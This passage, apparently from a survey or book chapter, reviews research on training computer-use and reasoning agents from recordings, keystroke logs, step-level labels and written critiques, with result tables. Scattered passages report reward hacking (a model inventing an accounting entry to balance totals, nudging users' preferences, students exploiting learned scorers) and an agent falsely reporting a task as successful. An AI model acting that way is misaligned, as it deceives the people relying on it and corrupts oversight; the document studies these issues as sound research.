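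Distance in pixels is a crude measure, since a click 30 pixels away may still land on the right button. Human reviewers therefore judged 576 of the larger model's steps. The model chose the right action in 85.9% of them, but when the action needed a screen position, it picked the right element only 52.4% of the time. In the painting program Krita, for example, it aimed at a panel on the far right when the correct tool was in a sidebar on the left. Overall, only 57.6% of steps were fully correct, even though the test supplied the person's correct history, which kept the model's earlier errors from building up.

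These results show that OpenCUA's models struggled with specialized software, which supports collecting more recordings of people using it. Nayak and colleagues did not test whether models learn more from continuous video than from screenshots, and left that training experiment for later.

Recording people is slow. The internet already has a vast number of software tutorials, but they don't include a log of what their makers clicked or typed. In *VideoAgentTrek*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained one model to find when an action happens in a video and identify its type, and another to work out details such as the position of a click or the words typed. Both learned from OpenCUA's raw recordings, where the log supplies the right answers. Lu and colleagues then applied the models to 39,000 YouTube videos and obtained 1.52 million steps.

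Many of these steps are wrong. In 23 hours of video with known actions, the first model found 70% of the actions, and 88% of its detections were correct. Reviewers checked 500 of the second model's descriptions and accepted 65.8%. If the two kinds of error are independent, the system finds and correctly describes a little under half of all actions. The first model found 76% of clicks but only 8% of single key presses, which often change little on the screen. That is a serious gap for recordings of experienced professionals, who may do much of their work with keyboard shortcuts.

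The noisy data still helped. Lu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the inferred steps, then on clean human recordings. It completed 14.1% of OSWorld-Verified tasks with a limit of 20 steps and 15.8% with a limit of 50. The same model trained only on the clean recordings completed 9.3% at both limits. Long tutorials may have taught the first model to use the extra steps. The result still depends on a smaller set of recordings with full logs, from which the system learned how actions look on video.

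### What the screen does not show

A screen recording shows what a person did but gives only hints of why. If the accountant reads the addendum on contract attorneys' fees during the recording, a model can connect it with the correction that follows, but the reason for the correction is missing if the accountant read the addendum last year or learned the rule over the phone. The recording also doesn't show options that the person considers and dismisses without trying.

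Reintjes, Chand and colleagues (2026), in *LegacyWorld*, measured how much use an agent can make of one recording. They assembled 28 Windows tasks, including adding a patient to a dental practice's records and setting up a payroll. Each task had two sets of step-by-step instructions. People wrote one set, with help from specialists in the software where needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the other after watching a single recording of an expert doing the task correctly. The recording highlighted mouse clicks but had no keystroke log. Everything else stayed the same, including the starting state, the goal and the checks on the result.

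Six agents attempted each task once with each set of instructions. The table gives the number of tasks out of 28. An invalid result is a wrong answer or an unintended change left behind in the files or records.

| Agent | Correct, expert-written instructions | Correct, generated instructions | Invalid results, expert-written | Invalid results, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22 | 14 | 3 | 3 |
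| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21 | 15 | 5 | 5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 | 13 | 4 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 12 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Of the four agents that could do a fair share of the work, Kimi K2.5 completed five fewer tasks with the generated instructions, and the other three completed six to eight fewer. Nearly all of the lost successes became failures in which the agent stopped or ran out of time without damaging anything. The invalid results were harder to spot. In one run, an agent reported that it had successfully added a patient, but it had saved the wrong insurance number.

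Reintjes and colleagues say a recording can miss things such as keyboard shortcuts, messages that appear briefly and assumptions that people in the field take for granted. Their comparison does not separate these causes, so some of the loss may come from Gemini's reading of the video and some from knowledge that was never on the screen. With one attempt per task, small differences between agents mean little. The experiment also tested instructions given to already trained models, not training, and it gave the agents the goal and the definition of success. The task would be harder for an agent that also had to infer those from the recording.

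### Speech and keystrokes as evidence of thought

Researchers can ask people to explain why they work as they do. Psychologists have long asked this of writers, either during the task, which they call thinking aloud, or afterwards. *Exploitation and exploration in text evolution* (2023) compares such reports with keystroke logs, which record every character a writer types or deletes. Logs can be collected without interrupting anyone, but they mostly show when writers concentrate their effort. Writers' explanations can supply the reasons, but talking during the task may change how a person works, and an account given afterwards relies on memory.

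Researchers have used keystrokes to train language software for at least a decade. *Keystroke dynamics as signal for shallow syntactic parsing* (2016) used the timing of key presses to help a program divide sentences into phrases. More recent projects try to work out what the writer was doing. *ScholaWrite* (2025) logged researchers' keystrokes over months as they wrote papers, and annotators labelled stretches of the log with the writer's apparent intention. The labels draw on a 1981 theory that divides writing into planning, putting ideas into words and reviewing. *IRIS* (2026) infers similar states from pauses and bursts of typing, and displays them so that writers can reflect on their habits.

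A keystroke log can also preserve some of the rejected options that a finished document leaves out. The system in *Can You See Me Think?* (2025) saves the text whenever a writer presses backspace, so it keeps wording that the writer then deletes. The researchers used these logs to inform a language model's feedback on essays. In the log of an accountant's memo, a deleted sentence might show that the writer first called the fees an expense and then changed their mind, but not why.

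None of these projects trained an agent on what professionals say while they work. VideoAgentTrek comes closest because it uses tutorials, whose makers usually explain what they are doing. Lu and colleagues had GPT-5 write the reason for each step from the action, the screen before and after it, and a transcript of the speech from a minute before to a minute after. The reasons rest partly on a person's own words, but those words were meant for learners and may leave out doubts and false starts. Their experiments varied the amount of video but not the narration, so the benefit of the narration is unknown.

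### Whose habits an agent learns

An agent trained on recordings also learns the habits of the people in them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their annotators may not have known the most efficient way to do a task, such as a keyboard shortcut or a short script. When asked to fill every blank cell in a spreadsheet with the value above it, one of their trained agents edited the cells one by one. It had not learned the command that fills them all at once, which a recording of a skilled spreadsheet user could have shown.

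The range of people recorded matters as well as their skill. *A11y-CUA Dataset* (Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues, 2026) recorded eight sighted people and eight blind or low-vision people doing the same 60 everyday tasks on Windows. The sighted group averaged 52 mouse actions and 21 keyboard actions per task. The group using screen readers averaged 179 keyboard actions and did not use the mouse. They took 211 seconds per task and completed about 85% of tasks, compared with 92 seconds and 99% for the sighted group.

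Some of the difference arose because the screen-reader users waited for the speech to finish and often repeated an action to check that it had worked. A pipeline like OpenCUA's, which leaves unnecessary steps out of training, could easily discard these checks as redundant. VideoAgentTrek's detector would miss most of the key presses. In AgentNet, between 57% and 64% of all actions are clicks, depending on the operating system, so a model trained on it will mostly learn to use a mouse.

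Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues then tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the same tasks. It completed 78.3% with its normal controls and 41.7% when it could use only the keyboard. With the screen magnified to 150%, so that it saw only part of the screen at a time, it completed 28.3%. An open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, fell from 20% to zero under both restrictions.

Agents still make mistakes, and a blind user who works by keyboard and speech needs to follow what the agent is doing and take over when it goes wrong. That is difficult when the agent jumps around the screen with a mouse. However, the restrictions only approximate real assistive technology, and nobody trained a model on the new recordings, so the study does not show that more varied data would close the gap it identifies. Gubbi Mohanbabu and colleagues also withheld the microphone audio from the dataset to protect participants' privacy, although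 it might have helped to explain people's choices.

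## Judging each step of a solution

A recording of the law firm's accountant shows what happened at each step, and step labels add whether the step was right. Developers use these labels for process supervision, which scores every step of a solution, whereas outcome supervision scores only the final answer. With step labels, developers could train the model that missed the $23,500 against the conclusion it drew from the zero balance without also discouraging it from matching the balances, which was correct.

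Outcome supervision can also reward a solution that contains a faulty step. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, give the example of a man who changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. Their model gave the right answer, 12, but wrote in one step that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". A program that checks only the answer would give this solution full marks.

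### From step scores to a choice

A process reward model takes the problem and the steps so far, and estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers train it on solutions in which each step is labelled, using the same logarithmic error as in imitation but computing it for each step's label instead of each token.

The simplest use of step scores is to generate several solutions to a problem and keep the one with the highest overall score, a procedure called best-of-N. This requires a rule for combining each solution's step scores into one number, and the solution selected can depend on the rule. Solution A below has one doubtful step, and solution B has four fairly good steps.

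| Rule | A: 0.99, 0.95, 0.60, 0.97 | B: 0.85, 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.55 | 0.52 | Each score is the chance that a step is right, given that the earlier steps are |
| Minimum | 0.60 | 0.85 | A solution is only as good as its weakest step |
| Last score | 0.97 | 0.85 | Each score is the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, so the last one takes account of all the steps |

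Multiplying the step scores penalizes long solutions. Forty steps at 0.99 each give 0.67, although no single step looks doubtful. Taking the lowest score instead ignores the number of weak steps, so a solution with one step at 0.60 gets the same score as a solution with four.

A process reward model can also guide a model as it writes a solution, by scoring several possible next steps so that the model can continue from the best. In reinforcement learning, it can score each step of an attempt. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives one version in which the reward for a step is the logarithm of its score. Solution A's rewards would be −0.01, −0.05, −0.51 and −0.03, so the third step receives most of the penalty. The rewards sum to −0.60, the logarithm of the product of the scores.

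### Step labels from people

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind compared the two kinds of supervision on grade-school word problems. Annotators saw each problem with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake in a model's solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something false, or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the right answer. After cleaning, the training set had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions.

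The table shows how often the models gave wrong answers and how often their right answers contained a wrong step. Imitating written solutions counts as process supervision here because the solutions supply every step.

| Training and choice of answer | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for final answers, majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitated written solutions, majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
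| Imitated written solutions, reward model trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitated written solutions, reward model trained on step labels | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The first two models were about equally accurate, but the one rewarded for final answers reached more of its right answers through faulty steps. The size of this gap is uncertain because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure falls to 7.9% if an error counts only when both raters marked it, and rises to 31.7% if one rater's mark is enough.

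The last two rows show less benefit from step labels. A reward model trained only on final answers did almost as well as one trained on people's verdicts on each step. Its predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time and the final-answer labels it had learned from 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model found it easier to recognize a correct step than to work out the answer. In mathematics, wrong steps seldom lead to right answers, so they warn that the result may not hold in other fields.

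In 2023, Hunter Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI released PRM800K, a much larger set with 800,000 labels on about 75,000 solutions to competition problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. OpenAI screened the labellers, who marked each step as positive, negative or neutral. Neutral covered ambiguous cases, such as a step that is valid but a poor suggestion. The researchers mostly showed labellers solutions that had wrong final answers but that the current reward model rated highly.

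When it had 1,860 solutions to choose from for each problem, the process reward model picked a correct one 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers and 69.6% for majority voting. The two reward models were trained on different sets of solutions, so the gap does not come from the type of label alone. Process supervision also did better in smaller experiments with matched data, but the labels in those experiments came from the large process reward model instead of people.

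Labellers stopped at the first wrong step, which saved work. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention because "correct" can become ambiguous after a mistake. If one line gives 6 × 7 as 48 and the next correctly doubles 48 to 96, a labeller could reasonably mark the second line right or wrong.

The rule of stopping at the first error leaves all later steps unlabelled, including unrelated mistakes, good work and any recovery. If the first error in a 19-step reconciliation comes at step 5, the last 14 steps get no labels. Uesato and colleagues instead marked every step after the first major mistake as incorrect, even if the step was sound.

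In *ToolComp* (2025), a test of models that use several software tools, annotators rewrote each bad step before the model continued. This takes more effort but produces labels for the whole task and a correction for every error.

### Step labels without people

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced the labellers with a calculation:

1. Cut a solution off after the step to be labelled.
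2. Have a model, the completer, finish it eight times.
3. Compare the eight answers with the known answer.
4. Label the step correct if any of them match, or use the fraction that match as its score.

This gave them about 440,000 labelled solutions, which they used to train a process reward model. Reinforcement learning with that reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH, the source of PRM800K's problems, from 28.6% to 33.0%. With a reward model trained on final answers, accuracy reached 31.3%. Their automatic labels also gave better results than PRM800K for choosing among solutions. The researchers attributed this to having four times as much data and to differences between PRM800K's solutions and those of the models they tested.

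The researchers compared the automatic labels with their own on 160 steps from grade-school problems. With four completions per step, 86% of the automatic labels matched theirs, but agreement fell with more completions.

That could happen because the label measures what the completer can do from a given step, which is only indirect evidence about the step itself. Suppose the completer has a 10% chance of reaching the right answer from a certain step. At least one of eight attempts will then succeed 57% of the time. A wrong step that the completer sometimes recovers from would therefore be labeled "correct" 57% of the time, while a right step in a hard problem would be labeled "wrong" 43% of the time. With 32 attempts, the wrong step would be labeled "correct" 97% of the time. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) likewise finds that such labels correlate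 poorly with human ones, regardless of how many completions the method uses or how capable the completer is.

*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared labels from different sources by training the same 7-billion-parameter model on each set. It tested the models on ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The benchmark's F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones, and a model needs both to score well. The last column gives average accuracy on mathematics tests when the reward model chose among eight solutions.

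| Source of step labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 56.5 | 64.9% |
| A model asked to judge each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| Completions | 860,000 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Completions (Math-Shepherd's data) | 440,000 | 28.9 | 64.3% |

Human labels were clearly best for finding errors, although they were fewer in number. On the hardest problems, the model trained on human labels found the first error in 29.8% of flawed solutions, and the one trained on Math-Shepherd's data found it in 4.0%. Best-of-8 accuracy hardly varied, and no reward model beat a majority vote, which scored 66.2%. Best-of-8 accuracy gives full credit for a right answer reached by wrong steps, so it doesn't measure whether a reward model detects those steps.

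The best way to combine step scores also depended on the labels. Taking the product or the minimum worked best for reward models trained on verdicts from people or a judging model, while taking the last score worked best for those trained on completions.

But in mathematics, people are no longer the only good source of judgments about steps. Zhang and colleagues also built training data by keeping only the solutions where completions and a judging model agreed on the location of the error, about 40% in one test. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on data filtered this way scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. OpenAI's o1-mini, a general reasoning model that they asked to check the steps, scored 87.9. *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) cites ProcessBench as evidence that trained process reward models do worse than general models on problems unlike their training data,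 so it takes its step scores from a general-purpose decision model without training it further.

### Why DeepSeek relied on final answers

In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes a reasoning model trained largely without step labels. An early version learned by reinforcement learning from a program that checked its final answers and their format. Its accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The company gives three reasons for not relying on process reward models:

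- It is hard to define what counts as a single step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. Automatic labels may not be good enough, and people can't label enough steps.
- A model trained against a learned judge will end up exploiting its mistakes, and retraining the judge takes computing power and complicates the process.

DeepSeek found process reward models useful for ranking finished solutions and guiding a search, but not worth the extra computation in large-scale reinforcement learning. It added that its failed attempts do not prove the approach can't work.

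Final-answer training depends on answers that a program can check. DeepSeek acknowledges that its reliable checks do not extend well to long-form writing, and financial analysis presents the same difficulty. Even when answers can be checked, a model may learn to guess a result and confirm it instead of deriving it. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026), a study of such shortcuts on science tests, conjectures that final-answer rewards encourage them and suggests penalizing them during training. The study did not include a training experiment to test this.

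### Steps that are unusual but not wrong

DeepSeek's first two objections are at least as serious for office work. An accountant may open a bank statement that turns out to be irrelevant. This is not a mistake by Uesato and colleagues' definition, because nothing has to be undone. *ToolComp*'s test is whether a step is a reasonable action towards the answer, which depends on what the accountant knew at the time. A labeller who already knows which files matter could easily mark the step wrong.

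Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, found both kinds of misjudgment when they applied general process reward models to data-analysis agents. In one example, an agent guessed the name of a data field and got an error message. The reward models penalized such steps, although agents often learn a file's layout by trial and error. In another, the agent's code ran without an error and saved a map, but the map lacked the 5.5-kilometre risk zone it was supposed to show. A reward model marked that step correct. Using these reward models to choose among solutions worked no better than a majority vote.

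Their own model, DataPRM, has a third label for exploratory steps and can run code to inspect intermediate results. When it chose among solutions, the agents' results improved by 7.21% on one test and 11.28% on another. Using it in reinforcement learning also worked better than rewarding outcomes alone. These gains come from data analysis, where a judge can rerun the code, which is harder to do with a negotiation or a phone call to a client.

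People also find these steps harder to judge. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two people independently labelled every step that agents took in tasks using tools. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, and their Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance, was 0.767. Open-ended tasks were more ambiguous. Three reference models agreed with the final human labels only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time, so general models were a weaker substitute for people here than in mathematics. The annotators had computer science degrees and at least a year's experience with language models, which does not qualify them to judge an unusual step in accounting or law.

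*Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) describes two other sets of human labels for computer use. CUARewardBench labels only the key good and bad actions in a task. CUAStepBench covers 177 applications and labels every step, but only as right or wrong, with no label for reasonable exploration.

### Rewarding methods people endorse

Another argument for process supervision is safety. Under outcome supervision, training reinforces whatever raises the measured result, including actions that corrupt the measurement. Uesato and colleagues imagine an assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction, which could get more reward by nudging people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action on its own merits, an action gets no extra reward for the changes it later causes in users. The assistant could still manipulate people, but training would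 no longer reinforce manipulation because of its results.

In accounting, for example, a model rewarded whenever two accounts balance could invent an entry to cover the difference. A reviewer who judged each step would reject that entry even though the totals agreed.

The argument depends on how the steps are judged. Math-Shepherd labels each step by whether it tends to lead to the right answer, without anyone endorsing the method used. Its labels therefore lack the protection that Uesato and colleagues describe, and human labels would lack it too if the labeller simply approved whatever had worked.

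Judging each step also requires people who understand the work. A program can measure how much power a chip design uses, but only someone who knows how to design chips can judge the decisions behind it. Experts can also reject good methods that they don't recognize. DeepSeek left its model's reasoning unconstrained partly because it suspected that human patterns of reasoning would limit the model.

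The main objection is that a model can learn to write steps that merely look right. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* warns that if a process reward model rewards plausible steps instead of valid ones, the trained model may sound correct while becoming less reliable. *Causal Reward Adjustment* (2025) shows illogical steps in mathematical solutions that received high scores. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) cites studies in which trained models added correct but unnecessary steps, or wrote very few steps, without getting more answers right.

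The way rewards add up can produce both habits. If each step's reward is its score, ten trivial steps at 0.99 add 9.9 to the total. If the reward is the logarithm of the score, every step scored below 1 lowers the total, and a single leap scored at 0.60 lowers it by 0.51, which is less than the 0.60 lost over the four steps of solution A.

Even perfect labels would apply only to the written steps. Uesato and colleagues point out that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network without appearing in the text. They present the argument about manipulation as a reason for further work rather than a result, because school word problems offer nothing to manipulate.

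Some researchers limit the role of the learned judge. Posterior-GRPO, a code-writing method listed in the survey, makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the program. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces predicted verdicts with automatic checks, such as whether a step returns the right type of data. Persuasive wording can't change the result of such a check, but the check covers only what someone can specify in advance. In the law firm's accounts, it could confirm that the model had compared two balances and found them equal, but it would still miss the $23,500.

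## Written critiques and corrections

A step label could mark the conclusion drawn from the law firm's zero balance as wrong, and a written critique can add the reason and the correction. An accountant might write that the contract attorneys' fees are in an expense account, but the addendum treats them as costs the client repays, so the $23,500 belongs among the recoverable costs.

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from programming. The task is to add up the three smallest positive numbers in a list. The model's program sorts the list and adds the first three numbers, so for −5, 0, 2, 3 and 4 it returns −3 instead of 9. A failed test would have shown only that the program was wrong. The annotator wrote that it finds the three smallest numbers, not the three smallest positive ones, and needs to disregard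 zero and negatives, which takes one extra line of code.

Supervised fine-tuning needs a text to reproduce and reinforcement learning needs a score, so developers have to turn a critique into one or the other. The main methods differ in what the model reads during training and what it learns to write:

| Method | What the model reads | What it learns to write |
|---|---|---|
| Revise and imitate | The request | The revised answer |
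| Critique fine-tuning | The request and an answer that may be wrong | The critique |
| Corrected action | The situation before a mistake | The right action |
| Critique and correction | The situation, the mistake and a warning about it | The critique, then the right action |
| Scoring | The request and one or more answers | A critique that ends in a score or a choice |

### Revising the answer and imitating the revision

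In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to read model-written summaries of Reddit posts and describe the most important shortcoming of each. A model then used the feedback to write five revisions of each summary and picked the one that seemed to follow it best. Finally, the researchers trained GPT-3 to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

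After feedback training on 5,000 examples, GPT-3 wrote summaries that evaluators preferred to human-written ones 31.3% of the time, compared with 28.9% after training on human-written summaries. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so the difference could easily be chance. Preference labels were more effective in the same study. Using them to choose the best of 64 summaries from a model without fine-tuning gave better results than any fine-tuned model alone. Choosing among 64 summaries from the feedback-trained model raised the figure to 50.8%, about level with the human writers.

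The revisions often failed to fix the fault described in the critique. The model fixed a summary's most important fault 30.8% of the time without feedback and 49.6% of the time with it. Picking the best of five revisions made with feedback raised the rate to 57.4%.

Chen and colleagues applied the method to short Python tasks that a 6-billion-parameter model had failed in all 30 attempts. People wrote critiques of the failed programs and made the smallest corrections needed to pass the tests. A second model learned from 44 of these examples how to apply a critique, and repaired 78 more programs for the original model to imitate. The table shows how often the original model solved a test task on a single attempt.

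| Training data | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| None | 26% |
| The dataset's reference programs | 22% |
| Programs corrected by people | 33% |
| Programs a model revised using people's critiques | 36% |
| Programs InstructGPT revised using its own critiques (best version) | 25% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the revised programs were easier to learn from because they resembled the model's own code. DAIL rewrites human solutions for the same reason. The test had only 100 tasks, though, so the lead over people's corrections is about three tasks.

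People also wrote better critiques than InstructGPT. In a sample of 50, InstructGPT found nothing to fix in 14% of the programs, although all had failed their tests, and 8% of its critiques were irrelevant. But InstructGPT also wrote the revisions in that comparison, so the 11-point gap does not isolate the value of a human critic. Models have improved a lot since then, and most later experiments use a model as the critic.

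### Learning to write the critique

*Critique Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Yue and Chen, 2025) trained smaller models to write critiques, without a revision step. It used 50,000 questions from educational websites, with answers of uneven quality, and the teacher model, GPT-4o, wrote a critique of each answer for the smaller models to learn from. In the tests, the trained models only had to answer new questions. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

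| Model | Before training | Imitating GPT-4o's answers | Writing GPT-4o's critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 20.3% | 24.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.4% | 36.8% | 48.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 37.8% | 50.4% | 57.1% |

The teacher and the questions were the same in the last two columns, so the gain comes from the kind of text the models learned to write. The strongest model still reached 55.2% with shorter critiques, so length does not explain the gain. When that model was trained to imitate the original answers, including their errors, its accuracy fell to 35.1%. Faulty work that would spoil a set of demonstrations can therefore still be useful with critiques attached.

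Some of GPT-4o's critiques were wrong, and the quality of the critic mattered. With the weaker GPT-4o mini as teacher, the strongest model reached 52.0%. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) also compares critics. After one round of self-correction on AIME 2024, a model trained on DeepSeek-R1's critiques scored 40.0% and one trained on its own critiques scored 33.3%, a difference of two problems out of 30.

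Imitating people's critiques has had mixed results. In *EnGRICH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two models on 12,000 human critiques comparing pairs of answers, then tested how often the models picked the better answer. Average accuracy on seven tests fell from 62.9% to 61.4% for one model and rose from 63.1% to 65.2% for the other. Judging answers is a different task from solving problems, so this does not contradict Wang and colleagues' result.

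### Training agents on their own mistakes

When an agent makes a mistake, the action it should have taken is usually obvious. In *Beyond Corrected Actions*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether explaining the mistake adds any benefit beyond supplying that action.

The students were Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano 4B and three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 (E2B, E4B and 31B). The critic was a teacher model, Gemma 4 31B, so in one case the critic and the student were the same model. The students worked on two kinds of task. In the airline and retail parts of τ²-Bench, an agent uses software tools to serve a simulated customer and must follow a written company policy. In WebShop, the agent searches an online shop and must buy an item that meets every requirement in a request. The tests had 60 customer-service tasks and 100 shopping requests, with 16 attempts at each.

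The method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), has three steps:

1. The student attempts each training task 16 times.
2. The critic reviews every action. For each mistake, it writes a one-sentence critique and the exact action the student should have taken.
3. The student trains on the reviewed attempts. Each mistake stays in the record, followed by a fixed message that flags it, and the student learns to write the critique and then the right action. It also learns to repeat its correct actions, at a tenth of the weight.

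The critic writes as if it were the student, for example "I skipped the required verification before updating the reservation". It is given information the student lacks, including the reference actions and evaluation criteria in the customer-service tasks and the target product in WebShop. After training, the student works without a critic or flags.

As in DAgger, the corrections apply to situations the student itself reached. The usual approach, action distillation, removes the mistake from the record and trains only on the right action. Zeng and colleagues compared action distillation with CAFT and two partial versions of it, using the same attempts and critic's notes for all four methods. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts.

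| Tasks | Student | Before training | Action distillation | Full CAFT | CAFT, critique only | CAFT, correction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5 | 35.9 | 46.6 | 42.6 | 37.0 |
| | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4 | 49.7 | 52.1 | 53.2 | 49.3 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 65.1 | 66.7 | 69.4 | 69.4 | 67.0 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8 | 52.1 | 60.3 | 59.3 | 57.6 |
| WebShop | Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1 | 54.6 | 65.3 | 60.3 | 55.9 |
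| | Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1 | 59.2 | 62.6 | 59.5 | 58.0 |
| | Gemma 4 31B | 53.1 | 59.6 | 61.0 | 60.4 | 57.9 |
| | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3 | 31.6 | 58.9 | 54.8 | 37.1 |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight comparisons, by an average of 8.4 points. The average is 5.6 points without Nemotron's 27-point gain on WebShop.

More surprisingly, a student that learned only to explain its mistakes (critiques) did better every time than one that learned only what to do instead (corrections). This may be because a good explanation already implies the right action. If the critique is that the agent clicked "Buy Now" before choosing the requested colour, the next step is obvious, and the same rule applies to other purchases.

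The critic model also simulated the customer in the customer-service tests and judged part of the outcome, so some of the gain on those tests could come from learning what suits that model. WebShop has no such overlap, and its gains were at least as large on average.

Zeng and colleagues also had the three smaller students imitate the teacher's successful attempts. On customer service, two of them did slightly better with imitation than with CAFT, and better still with a mixture of both. On WebShop, imitation cut the students' success rates to between 15% and 19%, lower than before training, because they copied the teacher's searching without settling on a purchase.

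A second round of CAFT raised every student's score on WebShop, by 5.3 points on average, but on customer service it raised two students' scores and lowered two. In the one case tested, Nemotron on customer service, reinforcement learning that started from the CAFT-trained model ended about 5 points ahead of runs that started from the untrained model or from a model trained to imitate the teacher.

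In a further test, the critic replaced each mistake it detected as the students worked. The trained students needed fewer corrections than before. On WebShop, however, their success rate with this help was 68% to 75%, compared with 80% to 81% for the untrained students. The critic apparently tended to miss the mistakes that remained.

### What the critic has to know

Zeng and colleagues repeated the customer-service experiment with critics that had less information or simpler instructions. The percentages are for full CAFT.

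| What the critic had | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Nemotron 3 Nano 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference information and detailed instructions | 46.6 | 52.1 | 60.3 |
| Reference information and simple instructions | 40.1 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| Detailed instructions only | 34.2 | 44.7 | 57.7 |
| Simple instructions only | 32.9 | 43.3 | 57.2 |

Taking the reference actions, evaluation criteria and customer's hidden scenario away from the critic lowered the students' scores by 7.5 points on average. Simplifying the critic's instructions while keeping that information lowered them by 2.7 points on average. That drop was 6.5 points for Gemma 4 E2B, the weakest student, and 2.1 for Gemma 4 E4B, while Nemotron's score did not fall. Both Gemma students did worse with explanations from a critic that lacked the reference information than with bare corrections from a fully informed critic (action distillation).

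The experiment involved no people, so it applies to human critics only by analogy. It suggests that buyers of critiques should worry more about what reviewers can see than about how the guidelines are worded. For example, an accountant reviewing the reconciliation without the firm's addendum may write a convincing but mistaken explanation.

But the experiment does not show that an answer key makes expertise unnecessary, because somebody has to write the key, and for new professional work that will usually be an expert. Lacking a key might also hurt people less than it hurt the uninformed critic, which had only the conversation, the company policy and a description of the tools. An experienced accountant knows what such files normally contain and can ask for a missing document.

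### Using critiques to train a scorer

Experts can't comment on every attempt in reinforcement learning, but their critiques can also be used to train a model that scores attempts in their place. Ye and Benton (2026) studied this approach in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using teacher models instead of experts. Claude Opus 4.1 assessed short stories by one student model, Qwen3-8B, and Claude Opus 4.5 assessed research plans by another, Claude Haiku 4.5. A smaller scorer learned to reproduce the teacher's assessments, and the student was trained on its scores. Every few hundred steps, the teacher assessed the student's new work, and the scorer learned from those assessments too.

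Direct training on the teacher's scores took on the order of 100,000 assessments. With the scorer, Qwen3-8B improved just as much using a third as many assessments, and about 80% as much using a twentieth. Haiku 4.5 achieved the full improvement using a tenth.

The scorer needed the written part of the assessments. When Ye and Benton trained it on the teacher's numbers alone, the student began to exploit it within 200 steps of every update, and the scorer's scores rose while the teacher's ratings of the stories fell. A scorer trained on only the written feedback did as well as one trained on both. They ran each method only once or twice, and even the version that used the fewest assessments began with 3,000. People would need 2,500 hours to write that many at 50 minutes each, the median in an OpenAI study of human code reviewers.

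A scorer that writes critiques can still reach the right verdict for bad reasons, especially when it only has to choose between two answers. Li and colleagues therefore reward the critique as well as the choice. One model learns from the 12,000 human critiques to list the points that a good critique should cover, much like a rubric, and another checks each point. With m points correctly covered, u missing and e misstated, the critique's score is

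2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A critique that covers two points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 4/7, or 0.57. The scorer gets this as a bonus only if it also chose the right answer. The same system then supplies points for 48,000 pairs that have preference labels but no critiques.

This raised average accuracy from 65.9% to 69.2% for one model and from 67.4% to 70.3% for the other, compared with rewarding only the right choice. In a separate test on the larger model, removing the bonus increased the share of right choices that came with unreliable critiques from 17% to 26%. GPT-5.5 judged reliability by comparing the model's critiques with human ones. The human critiques were therefore useful for checking the model's critiques, even though they were poor text to imitate.

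*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (2026) trains a critic without human critiques by rewarding it when its advice leads an agent to succeed. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the critic raised a small model's success rate by 25 points. On tasks that take only one pass, however, the critic could learn to earn the reward without criticizing anything, by writing out the whole solution for the agent to copy.

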